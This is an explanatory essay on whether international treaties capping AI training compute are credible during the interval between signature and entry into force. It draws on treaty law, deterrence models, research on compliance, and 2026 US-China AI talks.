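# Credibility of international agreements on AI limits signed before they take effect

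## What happens between signing an agreement and its taking effect

Many international agreements do not immediately bind the states that sign them. A government signs, seeks approval at home, formally commits itself, and then waits for the agreement to take effect. The wait can last from a few months to more than a decade. During that time, the other parties have to judge the agreement's credibility, meaning how much reason they have to believe that a state will keep its promise when it would benefit from breaking it.

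In a hypothetical case, two states sign a treaty on 1 January 2027 that caps the computation any developer in either country may use to train a single artificial intelligence (AI) model. The cap takes effect on 1 July 2028, after both states have finished their domestic procedures. For the 547 days in between, neither government has to enforce the cap, though both have signed the treaty.

### The stages of a treaty

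Officials authorized by their governments first negotiate a text and settle it as final. Most of the rules for what follows come from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, itself a treaty that the United States signed in 1970 but has never ratified.

A minister or head of government signs the agreement. Signature alone can bind a state if the text provides for that, as many routine agreements do. More important treaties usually also require ratification. By signing one of these, a government shows that it accepts the wording and intends to seek approval. Until the state ratifies the treaty, it has only a narrow duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

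Domestic approval depends on each country's constitution. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides. After domestic approval, a state ratifies the treaty, which means it consents to be bound, normally by handing a signed document to the other party or to whoever keeps the treaty's records. In the United States the president ratifies treaties, though people often say the Senate does. A president who has the Senate's consent can still hold the document back, so a treaty can stall at either step.

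A treaty enters into force when the condition set in its text is met. That condition may be a date, a number of ratifications, ratification by particular states, or some mixture, so one state's ratification is not usually enough. The Paris Agreement on climate change opened for signature in April 2016 and entered into force that November, while the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea opened for signature in December 1982 and did not enter into force until November 1994.

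Entry into force is the date from which the treaty binds the states that have ratified it, and the interim period is the time between signature and that date. A limit in the treaty may take effect later. New START, the US-Russian treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, entered into force in February 2011 but gave the two countries until February 2018 to meet its central limits. In the invented case, the drafters chose to have the limit take effect on the day the treaty enters into force. The last stage is implementation, when governments issue regulations, fund an agency and admit inspectors. Some of that work can begin long before the treaty enters into force.

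Political commitments skip most of these steps. A joint statement or an understanding between leaders creates expectations but no legal duty, so it does not need ratification, and a government that drops it breaks no treaty. A document's title does not settle whether it is a treaty or a political commitment, and a "memorandum of understanding" can be either. Lawyers look at whether the parties meant to create legal obligations, judging largely from the wording and from whether the document has clauses on ratification and entry into force.

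Even with a political commitment, there is a gap between when governments announce it and when they put it into practice, often with no deadline for doing so.

### What a limit on AI would cover

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers produce such a model by training it: they run very large amounts of text and other data through a network and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the usual kind of language model there is a standard estimate:

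C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The six is there because each parameter takes part in roughly two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the software works out how to correct it. (Some models use only part of their network on each token, and for those N counts only the active part.)

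Suppose the cap in the invented case is 10^26 FLOP. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, about 2 per cent over the cap. An Nvidia H100-class chip sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations per second in training. At that rate, 100,000 of them would reach the cap in 29 days.

Deployment follows training and begins when a developer uses the model or lets others use it. A government can regulate either stage, and China's binding rules mostly start from deployment. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express in September 2026 that the key question under those rules is whether a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind such a service, but their authority to do so comes from the company's role as a service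 provider. A separate Chinese framework recommends that developers validate safety during training, but it is guidance and gives outside evaluators no enforceable right to be present.

Zhao contrasted this with a proposal from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, to place an independent evaluator inside each laboratory. The evaluator would have continuing access to training, and checkpoints would apply when a model showed specified dangerous capabilities. American law does not require this arrangement.

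Deployment is the easier stage to monitor, since a release is a public act by a company that regulators can identify. But a rule about public services does not obviously apply to a model that its developer keeps for internal use. Another weakness, which Zhao pointed out, is that a company that publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters) for anyone to download may not clearly count as providing a service, and the company has little power to withdraw copies once people have them. A limit on training would cover both cases, but somebody would have to check what goes on inside data centres.

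### Why the gap matters

The most direct problem is that a rival can use the time to train models above the cap. If the developer with 100,000 chips runs them without a break from signature to entry into force, it can train a model with about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP, nineteen times the cap, and the cap itself does not yet forbid this. Signing may even make such training more likely, because a developer that expects a cap in July 2028 has a reason to do its largest runs sooner. A training cap is especially vulnerable to this because it does not cover a model finished in June 2028, whereas a limit on deployment would still apply to that model in July.

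How much a 547-day interim period matters depends on how close the two sides are. After his September 2026 summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, President Donald Trump said of the American lead in AI, "We're leading by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was boasting, and he added that some people put the lead at two years. If a year and a half is about right, the interim period in the invented case is as long as the whole lead. A leading state that slowed down at signing while its rival carried on could have no lead left when the agreement took effect. The trailing state worries instead that the cap will keep it in second place. Zhao expected Beijing to weigh the competitive consequences as well as the safety benefits of any American proposal that also seeks to preserve US leadership.

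Governments also change, or lose the votes they need. Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress on 3 November 2026, two weeks before Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen. "The room for Trump to deliver whatever he promised has declined", the economist Guo Shan of Hutong Research said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. If the United States were one of the two states in the invented case, its president would sign two days before an opposition-controlled Senate convened, and would need two-thirds of the senators present to approve the agreement. The cap would take effect four months before a presidential election.

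Even a leader who stays in office may not hold a position for eighteen months. In September Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He later told Asia-Pacific leaders at the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Then, on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). One can reconcile these statements, since a bilateral guardrail is not a global rule, but another government would be unwise to plan around any one of them.

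The trade talks between the same two leaders give a rough idea of how promises can be delayed. In September the two governments announced a consensus on lower tariffs for $30 billion of goods in each direction, mostly items such as farm products and holiday decorations. By mid-November the deal was still not final. Guo asked how the two sides could discuss anything broader if they could not deliver on such a small amount. The two countries also kept competing around the time of the summit. The US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips on 16 November, and the new rule took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi held their talks.

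During the interim period, developers also find more efficient methods, which give them more capability from the same number of operations. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP therefore allows a stronger model in July 2028 than it did when the two states agreed on the figure.

States still need some time between signing an agreement and its taking effect to pass laws and prepare verification, the means of checking whether another party is keeping to the limits. A cap that bound both states on the day they signed, before either could check the other, would also have credibility problems.

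### What states have agreed on AI so far

As of late November 2026, no publicly known international agreement, signed or in force, limits the training of frontier AI. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not limit training.

The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, have announced several understandings. All of them look like political commitments, and they had led to little before 2026. The two governments opened an AI dialogue in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and never met in that format again, according to 世界新聞網's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*. The Biden administration, which had set up the dialogue, stayed in office for another eight months, so a change of government cannot be the whole explanation. In November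 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to AFP's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, little further cooperation had followed by May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch a new dialogue.

That dialogue took shape in September 2026. China's Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead it within the existing machinery for trade talks and have held a first session, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Its purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet also announced a bilateral channel for AI incidents but gave no date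 for it to start operating. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the two governments also left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each would have to tell the other. The two presidents have agreed to the channel, but the gap before it takes effect is open-ended, so outsiders cannot say when either government would be late in setting it up.

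On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing testing methods is useful and could one day help with verification, but it does not limit what either country may train.

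The November understanding on military AI goes further in substance but is less well documented. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Those are very different promises. The understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so there is no agreed text to settle which was meant. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) The Chinese foreign ministry wrote in its own account that the two countries should keep AI under human control, but it mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

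Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work in practice. Centrum.cz asked in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike, and found that the governments had published neither rules nor a way to check compliance. Either state would therefore have trouble saying how the other had broken the understanding.

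Trump's "joint guardrails" are even vaguer. He did not say what they would contain, when they would be negotiated or how they would apply in the two countries. If they did include a cap on training, it would still have to go through every stage, starting with negotiation.

The United States has also been making agreements with other partners. 曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, reports that a reporter asked about one of these at a Chinese foreign ministry briefing on 16 November. The reporter described it as an agreement on AI-related supply chains that the United States had signed with nine countries. The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded by complaining about closed and exclusive circles. If the reporter's description is accurate, the agreement deals with who supplies the industry rather than how large a model anyone may train.

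The US-China dialogue was due to meet again on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It remains unconfirmed whether the meeting took place or what came of it. No limit on frontier training has yet had an observable period between signing and taking effect, so the closest evidence comes from older weapons and environmental treaties.

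## How to judge whether a signed promise will be kept

A government can sign a limit on AI training in good faith and still want to break it eighteen months later. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the policy that suits a government when it makes a promise may not suit it when it has to keep the promise. Because each side can foresee this, two states acting in good faith may fail to reach a deal that would benefit both, or may sign one while each prepares for the other to drop it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

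### Comparing the gain from a breach with its cost

As a rough test, a state keeps a limit if

pL + R ≥ G

A state gains on average from breaking the limit only when G is larger than pL + R, where G is what it gains from the breach, p is the chance that the other party detects the breach in time to respond, L is what the state loses from that response, and R is what it loses at home. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) applied the same logic to treaties in general in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They argued that a punishment has to hurt the violator at least as much as the violation would benefit it. Whether the punishment is fair or proportionate doesn't affect whether it deters.

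In a hypothetical case under the invented 10^26 FLOP cap (from here on, the example cap), one of the two states would, at signature, gain 10 (G) from a secret training run above the cap, lose 20 (L) if the other side responded, and lose 2 (R) at home. The units are arbitrary, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real AI agreement. The test rearranges to p ≥ (G − R) / L, so the chance of detection, p, must be at least (10 − 2) / 20, or 0.4. Eighteen months of better chips and methods could raise the gain from the breach to 18. The chance of detection would then have to be at least 0.8, so an inspection system that only just passed the test at signature would fail it.

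| Situation | G | L | R | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signature | 10 | 20 | 2 | 0.4 |
| After the delay | 18 | 20 | 2 | 0.8 |
| After the delay, with a harsher response | 18 | 40 | 2 | 0.4 |
| After the delay, with a higher cost at home | 18 | 20 | 10 | 0.4 |
| After a much larger rise in the gain | 24 | 20 | 2 | Even certainty is not enough |

Detecting a violation in time matters more for AI agreements than for most treaties. If a country breaks a tariff agreement, its partner can raise tariffs in return, and the violator's gain stops when it backs down. A trained model remains after its developer stops training, and the developer can copy it. A large developer could finish a training run the size of the cap in about a month, so an inspector who finds the evidence in the sixth week is too late to prevent the model from being built. The other state can still retaliate,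 but it can't reverse the gain, and by then the violator may be better able to withstand the retaliation.

The values also differ before and after the cap takes effect. In March 2028, before the cap applies, a developer may have no need to hide a run above it, so p could be close to 1. But the other side's most obvious responses are to refuse to ratify or to start a large run of its own, which hurts the first state only as much as it wanted the treaty. R is also low, because the president or premier can truthfully tell the public that the cap does not apply yet. A state could therefore be quite unlikely to hold back in the months before the cap binds, even if it is quite likely to keep the cap afterwards.

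### What the comparison misses

Leaders act on the p they believe in. A government that is too confident about hiding a data centre may break the limit even when its rival would almost certainly find out. Mistakes by the other side matter as well. Suppose there is a chance f that it wrongly concludes a breach has occurred and punishes a state that kept the limit. Keeping the limit then has an expected cost of fL, and the condition becomes

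(p − f)L + R ≥ G

Frequent false alarms weaken the reason to comply, because a state that expects to be punished anyway has less to lose by having the model. With the signature-day numbers, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 raises the detection chance needed to deter cheating from 0.4 to 0.5. A government that believes its rival is already cheating will also find its own breach easier to defend at home, which lowers R.

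The test also treats a state as one actor, but in practice the gains and losses fall on different people. A developer and the security officials who want its model may get most of the gain, while exporters in another industry bear the losses from retaliation. If the first group has more influence over the leader, the state may break a limit that the country as a whole would benefit from keeping. The reverse can also happen, when an agency or a few senior engineers block a training run that the leadership wants.

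Some breaches are not calculated choices. Legal scholars such as Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, whose work Downs and colleagues discuss, attribute most violations to vague treaty language, governments that lack the capacity to keep their promises, and economic or social changes outside anyone's control. A developer could exceed the example cap because the agreement is unclear about whether later rounds of training on the same model count toward it. Raising L would do little to prevent this kind of breach, but a clearer definition would help.

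G and L also can't be measured directly. The test is most useful for showing the direction of a change's effect, and roughly how much one quantity must change to offset a change in another.

### What a state shows by signing

A government can try to make others believe it in two ways, which the political scientist Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, called tying hands and sinking costs. It ties its hands by arranging to suffer later if it goes back on its word, for instance by making a public pledge that voters will remember. It sinks costs by spending something now that it cannot recover whatever it does later, as in Fearon's example of mobilizing troops. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, because a leader who does not mean it would lose too much by sending the signal. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the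 idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in the 1950s was looking for ways to make American threats to go to war believable.

In the test, tying hands raises R or L. Sinking costs changes neither, because the state has already spent the money whether it keeps the limit or breaks it. But the spending gives the other side evidence about G, because a government that secretly expects to gain a great deal from breaking the limit has less reason to spend heavily on preparing to keep it.

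In practice, many steps both send a costly signal and create a commitment. Slantchev made this point about military actions, and it also applies to an AI limit. A government that pays to fit monitoring equipment in its data centres can't recover the money, and if inspectors would notice the equipment being removed, a later breach also becomes easier to catch. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, extended the distinction between signals and commitments from crises to institutions, which can serve as either.

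A state that has only signed an agreement has given up little and is only weakly bound by it. It has spent negotiators' time and perhaps made some concessions. Its leader has made a public promise, but keeping it depends on a domestic procedure that could fail without the leader being obviously to blame. Most of the political difficulty comes at ratification. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins 2005) explains that a government then needs support from people who want it to be bound as well as from people who simply like the policy. Opponents who expect the treaty to constrain the government will fight it harder, which makes ratification more difficult still. A president's signature on the example cap would therefore be much weaker evidence that the United States will keep its promise than the Senate's consent a year later.

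### Whether voters punish a broken promise

An audience cost is the domestic political harm a leader suffers for making a foreign policy commitment and then abandoning it. Audience costs are hard to observe in real crises because leaders who expect them avoid incurring them. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) instead ran experiments within public opinion surveys, asking people to judge a president's handling of a hypothetical crisis. He found that respondents punished leaders who made threats and then backed down. The penalty grew with the level of escalation and was strongest among politically active citizens, who have the most influence on policy.

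That establishes that audience costs exist, but a government considering a breach also needs to know whether they outweigh what it would gain. Trager objected in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz had not compared them with the support a leader would lose by going to war. A leader might lose some support by backing down and more by fighting, in which case the threat to fight was never very credible. Similarly, a president who breaks an AI cap may lose a few points of approval for inconsistency but may gain more by telling voters that the country was about to fall behind China.

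Threatening to act also differs from promising not to act, and a training cap is a promise not to act. Levy and colleagues argue in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* that if the public dislikes inconsistency, it should punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then goes in, just as it punishes one who breaks a threat. They tested this by building on Tomz's experiment. Even so, an unwanted war is visible and causes casualties, while an unusually large training run may look to most voters like a technology story.

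A survey experiment on trade is closer to the case of a treaty about regulation. Chaudoin (2012) told some respondents that their leader's policy broke an international agreement. Only those without an opinion on trade cared about the broken promise, while people who already favoured or opposed free trade hardly reacted. If opinion on AI works the same way, audience costs will be highest while most voters have no view on training limits, and will shrink as parties, companies and campaigners persuade people to take sides. Eighteen months between signature and taking effect is plenty of time for that to happen.

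Voters also can't punish a breach they don't know about. The test as written counts R in full whether or not anyone detects the breach, which is right for some costs, such as having to repeal a law or overrule a regulator. But an audience cost arises only on discovery, so for a secret run the condition is closer to p(L + R) ≥ G. With the same numbers, the chance of detection needed rises from 0.4 to about 0.45 at signature, and from 0.8 to about 0.82 after the delay. The changes are small because R is small in this example. Writing a limit into domestic law can create costs that apply even if no foreign inspector finds a breach.

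Most of this research concerns democracies, where, as Slantchev notes, open political competition is supposed to make a leader's signals easier to believe. China, one of the two likely parties to an AI cap, is a one-party state. Its leaders may well suffer politically if they back down publicly, but foreigners would have trouble seeing this, so it would do little to reassure the other party. Democracies may also respond to audience costs by not making the promise at all. *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design* (Böhmelt and Butkutė, 2017), a study of environmental agreements, suggests that democratic leaders who foresee trouble at home may avoid the more legally demanding treaties.

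### Why a good compliance record proves little

States mostly do what their treaties require, even though violations usually go unpunished. In the early 1990s several scholars concluded from this that enforcement hardly matters and that the way to improve compliance is to settle disputes, help governments that lack capacity and make behaviour more transparent. Downs and colleagues accepted the compliance record but disputed the conclusion, because states choose which treaties to sign and tend to choose ones they can keep. High compliance with little enforcement may therefore reflect undemanding treaties.

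One measure of a treaty's difficulty is depth, the extent to which it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. As depth increases, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits. In a model of two countries that would each charge 100 per cent tariffs without a treaty, an agreement to cut tariffs by 5 per cent holds if each side would respond to a violation by abandoning the treaty for two periods. The deepest cut the model can support is about 37 per cent, which requires a threat to end cooperation permanently.

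The model assumes that governments are patient, with a discount factor d of 0.95, so a loss in the next period counts for 95 per cent of the same loss now. A permanent punishment that takes away 1 unit per period, starting next period, is equivalent to losing d / (1 − d) units now. That is 19 units when d is 0.95 but only 4 when d is 0.8. A leader may discount the future that heavily if an election is close, or if they think that the first state to train a sufficiently advanced model can't be punished afterwards. That belief makes L small even if it is wrong.

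Downs and colleagues looked for evidence in the arms agreements the United States had made since 1945. The two SALT agreements set limits that were not hard to comply with. The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those already under construction. SALT II allowed the number of such missiles with multiple warheads to grow by 40 per cent between signature and 1985, and both sides' total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

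The treaties at the end of the Cold War fit their argument less well. START cut the strategic delivery vehicles it covered by about 30 per cent and warheads by 40 per cent, but had no serious provision for punishing violations. Downs and colleagues replied that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the country's earlier weapons programme was no longer a fair guide to what it would have built. That is plausible for START, signed in July 1991, but less so for the treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, signed in December 1987, when few people expected the Soviet Union to disappear. The researchers conceded that some deep agreements work with little enforcement.

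The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 demanded a lot of the leading naval powers by limiting their warships, and there was plenty of cheating. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent. According to the historian Robert Kaufman, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding to those it knew of or suspected. Even an inspection system that works perfectly may not deter cheating if the state that receives its reports is unwilling to act on them.

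Of all this research, the arms control cases come closest to a cap between two AI powers, because they involve a few wary rivals and weapons that each could use against the others. They suggest that the first AI limit the United States and China sign will likely be set above what their developers already plan to do. High compliance with such a limit would be poor evidence that either government would keep a stricter one, such as the example cap. That cap is far below what a large developer could otherwise train, so a government would give up a great deal by keeping it.

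### Do treaties change behaviour or pick out the willing?

The most careful statistical argument about whether signed promises are kept concerns a rule on foreign currency. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, so that an importer, for example, can obtain dollars to pay a foreign supplier. The promise is legally binding and permanent once made, but members can put it off indefinitely, so researchers can compare countries that have made it with countries that have not.

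Across up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, countries that had formally committed not to restrict payments did so in 26 per cent of yearly observations, against 76 per cent for those that had not. Much of that gap reflects differences in wealth, trade and past policy. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, controlled for economic conditions and for how long each country had gone without restrictions. She estimated that a country under the commitment had a 69 per cent chance of imposing restrictions, compared with 87 per cent for an otherwise similar country outside it. The effect was largest two years after a country had lifted its restrictions, at about 27 percentage points, and had practically vanished by the sixth year. She attributed the effect to reputation, since investors and traders can take their business elsewhere when a government breaks a formal commitment.

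Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data to argue that most of this was due to selection. The share of eventual signatories imposing restrictions began to fall about four years before they committed, and dropped from 70 to 31 per cent. The IMF generally urged countries to commit only once they had removed their restrictions. The governments that signed may therefore have been those that had decided to open up, and would have behaved much the same without the treaty.

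She could not measure a government's resolve directly, so she estimated it indirectly. Her model has one equation for whether a country makes the commitment and separate ones for whether committed and uncommitted countries impose restrictions. If a country was more willing to commit and less likely to restrict payments than the equations predicted, some unmeasured quality probably lay behind both. For committed countries, the correlation between the unexplained parts of the two equations was −0.53, which is strong evidence of such a quality. After allowing for it, she put the treaty's own effect at 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted restrictions and at almost nothing after that. In her estimate, selection accounted for between 31 and 95 per cent of the effect that the ordinary method attributed to the treaty.

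Simmons and Hopkins replied in the same issue of the journal that a treaty can deter governments that don't intend to comply from joining and still restrain its members when circumstances turn against them. They also argued that good behaviour before signing doesn't show the treaty was irrelevant, since a government may improve its policy because it is about to make a promise.

Simmons and Hopkins also raised a serious technical objection. Von Stein's equation for who commits included a variable that equals 1 only for countries that have already committed. Because that variable predicts commitment perfectly wherever it equals 1, a model of this type has no valid solution, even if the software reports one. When Simmons and Hopkins ran her model without accounting for selection, the estimate for countries one year past their last restriction rose only from 12.9 to 16.4 points. They concluded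 that most of the gap between the two articles came from other choices, above all how each had adjusted for the passage of time.

Another test compared countries that made the commitment with countries that had almost the same record and circumstances but had not made it. Between 42 and 47 of the 66 cases of commitment had a match. The matching criteria included openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system, as signs of a government's will to liberalize. In the year of signing, committed countries were 17.7 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, though the 95 per cent confidence interval just included zero. In the year after, the difference was 24.2 points, with an interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

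That interval is wide enough to fit either side's account of the effect's size. Even von Stein's lower figure implies that the commitment had some effect in the first year, so the stronger claim that it did nothing is hard to sustain. Matching also can't remove unmeasured differences. Simmons wrote in a later review that nearly all studies of how treaties influence states face this problem, and called the available remedies "highly imperfect".

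Three differences limit how far these findings apply to the example cap. The studies use "signing" to mean accepting an obligation that binds at once, so none of them measured behaviour between signature and entry into force. In Simmons's account, investors did the enforcing, but they would not punish a country for training a larger model and might well reward it. Finally, a government can benefit from opening its currency market even if its neighbours keep theirs closed, whereas a state that limits training becomes less safe if its rival doesn't do the same.

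Simmons expected currency liberalization to become easier to maintain over time, because governments dismantle the offices that ran the controls and businesses adapt to the new policy. A fixed ceiling on AI training, by contrast, gets harder to keep as chips accumulate.

If agreements are kept largely because the states that sign them were already inclined to comply, what a state did before signing deserves at least as much attention as its signature. A government that had already told its developers to plan for runs below 10^26 FLOP would be more likely to comply than one whose data centres made sense only for much larger runs. A short period of good conduct around the time of signing is weaker evidence. Von Stein found that countries were less likely to impose restrictions in the year they signed than in the years that followed.

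Simmons also compared types of government among the countries that had made the commitment. Democracy made little or no difference to whether they kept it, which casts doubt on the idea that voters keep a government to its word. But moving from well below average to well above it on a six-point scale of the rule of law lowered the probability of a violation by 45 percentage points. That scale came from a firm that assessed the safety of investments, however, and a country can treat foreign creditors scrupulously while breaking an agreement with a military rival.

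### Which treaties achieve their aims

The broadest survey so far, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended. The team gathered quantitative evaluations of treaties from every field they could. In an account published by Democracy Without Borders, the project's leader described a ten-year search of 11 databases that turned up 24,096 records, including 224 usable evaluations. The team then pooled the results of the 82 better-quality studies.

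Simmons and von Stein's dispute over Article VIII concerned a treaty in one of the few fields where treaties tend to work, so even the higher estimates may overstate how well treaties work in other fields. There is less evidence on the fields most similar to AI. The research protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists the environment, finance, health, human rights, humanitarian law and trade as examples of fields to compare, but not arms control. An average over such different treaties also obscures individual successes, and many of the underlying studies share the selection problem.

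Hoffman and colleagues found that, outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only treaty design feature within negotiators' control that showed any potential to improve results. This agrees with what Downs and colleagues had argued a quarter of a century earlier from evidence on tariffs and warships. But it doesn't show that adding penalties to a weak treaty would make it work, because the states willing to accept penalties may be the ones that already meant to comply. Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties worked more through socialization and shared norms than through slower legal processes. If that holds for AI, a signed cap could begin to influence officials and engineers before it binds anyone. However, two governments that regard each other as the main threat would struggle to develop shared norms, and a state deciding whether to hold back its own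 developers in 2027 would be unwise to count on them.

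## What a signature obliges a state to do before ratification

Each state would have one legal duty between signing the example cap and ratifying it. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a signatory to "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose of a treaty". Lawyers call this the interim obligation. It does not make the cap itself binding, and it is vague enough that both governments could claim to respect it while their developers trained models far above 10^26 FLOP.

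The duty begins when a state signs a treaty that still needs ratification, or when two governments exchange the documents that make up such a treaty. It lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that ratifies before the treaty enters into force stays under the duty while it waits, unless entry into force is "unduly delayed". The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, included this time limit in its 1966 *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* because some treaties take very long to come into force or never do. The Convention has no such limit for a state that has only signed, so a signatory that neither ratifies nor backs out can remain under the duty for decades.

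Article 18 covers only treaties, so it would not restrain either government if Trump and Xi put their "joint guardrails" in a joint statement.

The Convention would not directly govern a treaty between the United States and China either. China joined the Convention in 1997, but the United States has signed it without ratifying it. The duty would have to come from customary international law, meaning rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. The US State Department accepts that much of the Convention reflects custom, and American governments have generally treated Article 18 as custom, including for the nuclear test ban and the SALT II arms treaty. The International Law Commission already considered a signatory's duty "generally accepted" in 1966. Some American lawyers object that a president should not be able to take on a legal duty for the country before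 the Senate consents. Neither country accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so a government accused of a breach would probably never have to defend itself before a judge.

### Would a very large training run defeat the cap?

Gragl and Fitzmaurice (2019), in *The Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention*, call Article 18 one of the Convention's most opaque provisions. Part of the difficulty is the phrase "object and purpose", which the Convention never defines. Kritsiotis, in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty’s Object and Purpose*, counts seven places where the Convention relies on it.

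Suppose an American developer finishes a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, ten times the cap, in May 2028. Some lawyers think a signatory breaches Article 18 only if it makes later compliance impossible or pointless, as when a state promises to return a painting and then burns it. On that view the training run is lawful, because the United States can still keep every run below the cap from 1 July. The drafting history gives this view some support. The 1966 draft would have prohibited "acts tending to frustrate" a treaty's object, even during negotiations. The governments that adopted the Convention dropped the part about negotiations and replaced "tending to frustrate" with the narrower "would defeat".

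Others hold that a signatory must not violate the treaty's central provisions. The May run would then be a clear breach, since the cap is the treaty's main purpose. But this view brings the main promise into force at signature and makes ratification largely redundant, even though states that negotiate an eighteen-month delay presumably want that time before they are bound.

A third group looks at the state's motives. The International Law Commission based the duty on good faith and wrote of acts "calculated to frustrate" a treaty. It relied on a 1926 judgment about a nitrate factory in Upper Silesia that Germany had transferred to a private company after signing the Treaty of Versailles but before the treaty took effect. The court accepted that a signatory could be in breach if it misused its rights in that interval and later ratified, but it refused to presume misuse and found none. Under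 a good-faith test, a developer could carry out a run it had planned in 2026, but a government could not order one after signing to beat the deadline. Most of the evidence of motive would be in files that the other side cannot see.

Whether the May run defeats the treaty's object and purpose also depends heavily on what the treaty is for. If the two states want to limit the size of future training runs, the May run leaves that aim intact. If they want neither country to possess a model trained above 10^26 FLOP, the run defeats that aim on almost any view of Article 18, unless the developer deletes the model. Negotiators could remove most of this doubt with a sentence recording their shared understanding that completing a run above the cap after signature would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The sentence would not bind anyone as a treaty term before entry into force, but it would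 be strong evidence of what both governments meant.

Private companies would still be a problem. Article 18 restrains states, and under the general law of state responsibility a company's conduct counts as the state's only in limited circumstances, such as when the government directs it. The article also requires a state to refrain from certain acts, not to stop others from committing them. Washington could answer a complaint about the May run by pointing out that the developer acted on its own. Beijing could say the same about a Chinese developer, though it might have more trouble convincing others.

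A private 10^27 FLOP run in the interim period would probably not breach Article 18 if the treaty did not address such runs. Clearer breaches would involve irreversible acts. If the treaty required each state to lock away existing models above the cap, a government that published the weights of its own model beforehand would make that impossible, because it could not recall the copies. Destroying the only records of how many chips a country had bought could similarly undermine a treaty that relied on counting them.

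### Disowning a signature

A state can end the interim obligation by announcing that it will not become a party. The best-known example concerns the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court. The United States signed it on 31 December 2000, in the last weeks of the Clinton administration. On 6 May 2002 John Bolton, then an under secretary of state in the Bush administration, wrote to the UN Secretary-General that the United States did not intend to become a party and so had no legal obligations arising from its signature. People often call this "unsigning", but the UN still lists the American signature, with the letter in a note. The first Trump administration sent a similar letter about the Arms Trade Treaty in 2019.

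Bolton's wording closely followed Article 18, which suggests that even a government hostile to the treaty thought the signature had some legal effect. His letter also shows how easily a government can remove that effect, since Congress did not vote and the Convention requires neither reasons nor a notice period. Under the example cap, a federally funded training run could begin the same day a president sent such a letter.

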